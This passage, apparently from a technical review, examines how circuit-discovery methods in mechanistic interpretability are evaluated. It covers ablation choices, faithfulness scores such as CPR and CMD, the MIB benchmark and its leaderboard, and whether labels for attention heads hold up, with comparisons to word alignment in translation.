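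Wang and colleagues had replaced whole components with their average values over sentences containing three different names. The score rose substantially when Miller and colleagues instead replaced individual connections between components. It fell when they used values from a single other sentence rather than averages, and when they ignored the word positions specified in the circuit. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The test that best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which replaces connections at specific positions, gave a median score well over 100%.

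Even the order of averaging affects the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they averaged the percentages. Miller and colleagues also found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's logit difference was close to zero. An average near 100% can therefore include many prompts on which the circuit behaves quite unlike the model.

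These effects are large, as were the differences among the seven error rates, from 20.9% to 54.7%, that researchers got from one translation model configuration. But an extraction rule changes only how we read the weights, whereas each kind of replacement changes what the model computes. Miller and colleagues argue that the replacement partly determines the task. If we replace components with zeros, the circuit must include whatever the model uses to predict that the next word is a name. If we replace them with averages over similar sentences, that information is still there, and the circuit only has to determine which name comes next.

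They demonstrate this on the compiled model that calculates the fraction of tokens that are *x*. One of its connections carries information that the model uses only for each token's position. Replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same, but replacing it with zeros destroys the position information, so the circuit needs this connection only when zeros are used. An earlier study had used the circuit defined with zeros as the right answer while testing three discovery methods that relied on values from other inputs, and none of them fully recovered it. One of the three already tested individual connections. When Miller and colleagues adapted the other two to do the same and used the circuit defined with values from other inputs as the right answer, all three recovered it perfectly.

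They recommend testing a circuit in the form in which it was proposed, so a circuit made of connections needs a test that replaces connections. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), most studies still keep all the outgoing connections of every selected component. This can make a circuit look better than it is, because its components can use connections that the discovery method did not select.

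### A shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues removes some of this freedom. It fixes the replacement sentence for every prompt. It also scores submissions on a private test set, so researchers can't choose settings by their test results, as some did when they chose attention layers by AER. The tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each used only on tasks it can do, plus a fifth model with a planted circuit.

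A discovery method has to supply circuits of several sizes, where $k$ is the share of the model's connections that circuit $C_k$ keeps. Two scores summarise the results:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for methods that find components helpful for the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0 if circuits of every size match the intact model's logit difference. Mueller and colleagues suggest using CMD when the goal is to explain everything the model does on a task, including what it does badly. As with precision and recall, the choice of score depends on the purpose.

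The table gives some of their CMD results, where lower is better. For the planted circuit, it gives the chance that a method ranks a true connection above a false one, where higher is better.

| Method | Planted circuit | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Arithmetic, Llama | Hard science questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Replacing each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
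| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Edge attribution patching, averaged gradients | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.76 |

Edge attribution patching with averaged gradients did best on average. It only estimates the effect of each connection, yet it beat exact measurement on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran the exact method on fewer examples because it is slow, and the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many together.

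The planted circuit gives a different ranking. Information flow routes, which keep a connection if the vectors at its two ends are similar, do as well there as the best method overall. Edge attribution patching with average values, which isn't in the table, scores 0.78 there, better than the 0.73 for the version with values from the replacement sentences. On GPT-2, the average-value version has a much worse CMD, 0.29 compared with 0.03. Mueller and colleagues expected circuits found with replacement sentences to do better, because the CMD test makes the same kind of replacement. The deletion test for speech models favoured saliency maps in the same way.

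(MIB also has a second track, for methods that locate a concept inside a model's vectors, such as the carried 1 in an addition. A supervised method did best there, and the features of sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts, were no better than the vectors' ordinary dimensions.)

### A leading score of 5.6

In a shared task later in 2025, three teams submitted eight circuit discovery methods to MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging the scores of four methods gave a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2's choice of names, compared with 1.85 for edge attribution patching with averaged gradients. Another team discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data and got especially good CMD scores.

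*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) reported a much larger gain from training a ranking of components directly. Each training step picks a circuit size at random and adjusts the ranking so that a circuit of that size preserves the behaviour better. The method took first place on the MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

But circuits that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of only 1. A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits' logit difference in favor of the right answer is, on average, several times the model's. Arora and colleagues point out this flaw. Because the logit difference has no upper limit, very high values at some sizes can make up for poor ones at others, much as high precision can make up for low recall in AER. They also note that large circuits dominate the score. Half the area comes from circuits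 that contain more than half the model, so a random ranking gets about 0.25. Circuits of up to 1% of the model contribute only about 1% of the area.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares these released Matryoshka circuits with circuits from its own method on MIB's twelve combinations of model and task. The Matryoshka circuits had higher CPR, mostly because their logit difference exceeded the model's. Their average CMD was about 0.92, compared with about 0.24 for the paper's own circuits. A random ranking gets about 0.7 in MIB's own tests, so the leading method does worse than chance by this measure.

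Vaidyanathan and colleagues also propose a summary that caps faithfulness at 1 and gives small circuits more weight. The Matryoshka circuits led again on this summary because their faithfulness rises earlier as circuits grow. They therefore win on two summaries and lose badly on the third, although the circuits and the replacements are the same. For explaining a model, I would trust CMD or the capped score over CPR, since neither improves when a circuit's faithfulness goes above 1.

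### Whether the scores predict anything useful

Mueller and colleagues expect MIB to show which methods are best "in general, regardless of downstream application". Researchers once assumed much the same about AER, until Fraser and Marcu, among others, built translation systems from alignments and compared the results.

The nearest equivalent for circuits is a test in *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library from a company lab. *CircuitKIT* used ten methods to rank the components of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, removed the lowest-ranked 30%, and measured how much of its accuracy on yes-or-no questions the model retained. The model retained 98.6% with a method that learns which components to keep, 57.1% with edge attribution patching with averaged gradients (the best method in MIB's original tests), and 51.9% with random removal. Across the ten methods,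 faithfulness measured with values from contrasting prompts had a rank correlation of −0.78 with retained accuracy, so methods that found more faithful circuits tended to preserve less accuracy.

They also tried two other uses. When they stored less important components at lower precision, this kind of faithfulness didn't significantly predict accuracy (0.23), but faithfulness measured by replacing components with zeros did (0.73). They suggest this is because replacing components with zeros is more like the damage done by low precision. Fine-tuning only the most important 30% of the parameters worked no better than fine-tuning a random 30%, with an average difference of −0.001 over 16 combinations of method and model.

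The correlation of −0.78 comes from one model, one task and one random seed, and Seth and colleagues say that its sign changes across tasks. Several of the ten methods rank components by simpler properties, such as the size of their weights, rather than looking for circuits. The circuits also keep 70% of the model, so the result is weak evidence about small ones, and the study doesn't test CPR or CMD. The result is still enough to refute the idea that a faithful circuit is a good guide for every use. Researchers have to test the score separately for each use, as with alignments used for phrase extraction and for reordering rules.

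Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the more faithful of two equally large circuits also reproduces more of the model's answers. They ran four discovery methods on four tasks in ordinary language models, and measured faithfulness as the similarity between the full output distributions of circuit and model. For each pair of circuits from the same method, they compared faithfulness on one set of prompts with the share of matching answers on another. The more faithful circuit had fewer matching answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

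These errors were mostly small. In the misranked pairs, the favoured circuit matched only one or two percentage points fewer answers on average. That is a handful of the 300 test runs per task, and some of the difference may be noise. Errors were more frequent when faithfulness was measured by replacing components with zeros, at 38% to 44% of pairs, and for one method the average gap was nearly 12 points. But Geng and colleagues always counted matching answers while replacing components with values from other prompts. A circuit that does well with one kind of replacement and badly with the other will look misranked, so this result partly repeats the finding of Miller and colleagues. Both measurements also come from altered models, so the study compares two intervention scores and does not test either against a practical use of the circuits.

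Geng and colleagues trace the errors to the replacements. They took 100 misranked pairs and restored the original values on some connections outside each circuit. In 96 pairs, they found a set of connections whose restoration corrected the ranking, and the correction held on new prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so it would help to know how often the same search could overturn a correct ranking.

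### Heads named after their attention pattern

Researchers often name an attention head after what its attention weights seem to do. This raises the same question as attention heat maps, which is whether the weights explain the model's output. The published GPT-2 circuit contains "name mover" heads, which attend to a name and copy it to the output. A natural test is to replace these heads' outputs and check whether the model still gives *Mary* a higher probability than the other name.

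When Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this, the name movers appeared to matter little, with an effect of 0.14, while replacing another group, the "backup name movers", had an effect of 0.74. The labels look reversed because the backups take over when the name movers fail, which hides the loss. When the researchers also held various later components at their normal values to prevent them from compensating, the name movers had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60. An ablation that changes little therefore doesn't refute a label, just as the survival of *accessible* didn't show that the translation model had ignored *verfügbar*. However, holding components fixed doesn't always help. When the researchers did so for every eligible later component while searching for circuits, their results on GPT-2 and Llama got worse.

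In translation, some heads in language models seem to align words. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* interprets the heads that concentrate on source words as specialised in alignment between languages. Even if an intervention shows that such a head matters, it doesn't show that it matters *because* it aligns words. Researchers still infer that role by looking at the head's attention.

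Fuxa and Macháček chose the alignment heads for their speech translation system by scoring attention against word links, much as earlier researchers did, but their links came from GPT-5-mini instead of human annotators. The chosen heads are close together in the later layers. This selection involves no intervention, so it doesn't show whether the model relies on these heads to translate. To test that, one could replace their outputs and compare the damage with that from replacing the outputs of eight other heads in the same layers.

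*Translation Heads* (2026) tests its labels by ablation. It distinguishes "language heads", which encode the language to translate into, from "translation heads", which encode the meaning shared by a sentence and its translation. The top 5% of each kind have only 13% of their combined members in common. In translation from English, removing 1% of the language heads left the model unable to write in the target language, while removing translation heads lowered quality gradually. These different kinds of damage are good evidence that the two groups do different jobs, which a drop in quality alone could not have shown.

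A label for a set of heads can also be too narrow. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) selected heads in Llama and Aya, a multilingual model, by how much more they affected translation than a control condition. Removing the ten heads with positive effects also weakened both models' preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences in all eight languages tested, and removing the ten with negative effects strengthened it. Calling them translation heads would be true but misleading, since they apparently do something more general. To measure this problem, Vaidyanathan and colleagues subtract the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the intended task. In Qwen3, removing the heads ranked highest by one form of edge attribution patching disrupted the intended task as much as the best methods did for four of five tasks, but for three tasks it did even more damage to other tasks.

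### Published circuits are not a gold standard

Tests of circuits lack the independent reference that word alignment has. A bilingual reader can link *Buch* to *book* without knowing anything about the model, but nobody can tell which heads GPT-2 ought to use by reading the sentence about Mary and John. Researchers sometimes use published circuits as a substitute. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to find circuits, counts how many of the published components the agents recover. It argues that a match shows the agents found the real mechanism, because people identified those components independently of the agents' reward. But those people also relied on ablation, as the reward does. If both use similar replacements, the agents' circuits may match the published ones for that reason alone.

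Published circuits can also match the model poorly. In tests by Geng and colleagues, the published circuit for completing Python function documentation matched only 34% of the model's answers, and three of the four discovery methods found circuits that did slightly better on average.

Two quite different circuits may also pass the same test. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this non-uniqueness. In one of Seth and colleagues' comparisons on GPT-2, a method scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two faithfulness tests, although none of the 15 published heads was among its 15 top-ranked components. Twelve of those components were feedforward layers, and some of the published heads may rank lower. An annotator's alternative link can be added to the reference as a possible link, but two circuits with different components are competing explanations of how one model works, and a score based only on the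 output can't show which is correct.

The link between *Buch* and *book* concerns two words, and removing *Buch* from the input tests whether the output depends on it. A circuit also specifies which components carry the information and in what order, so changing the input is not enough to test it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) warns that a circuit can agree with the model on one prompt while computing a very different function. To test the claim that a name mover copies whatever name it attends to, for example, researchers need to change the name that reaches this head, leave the other heads unchanged, and check that the head's output changes to the new name.
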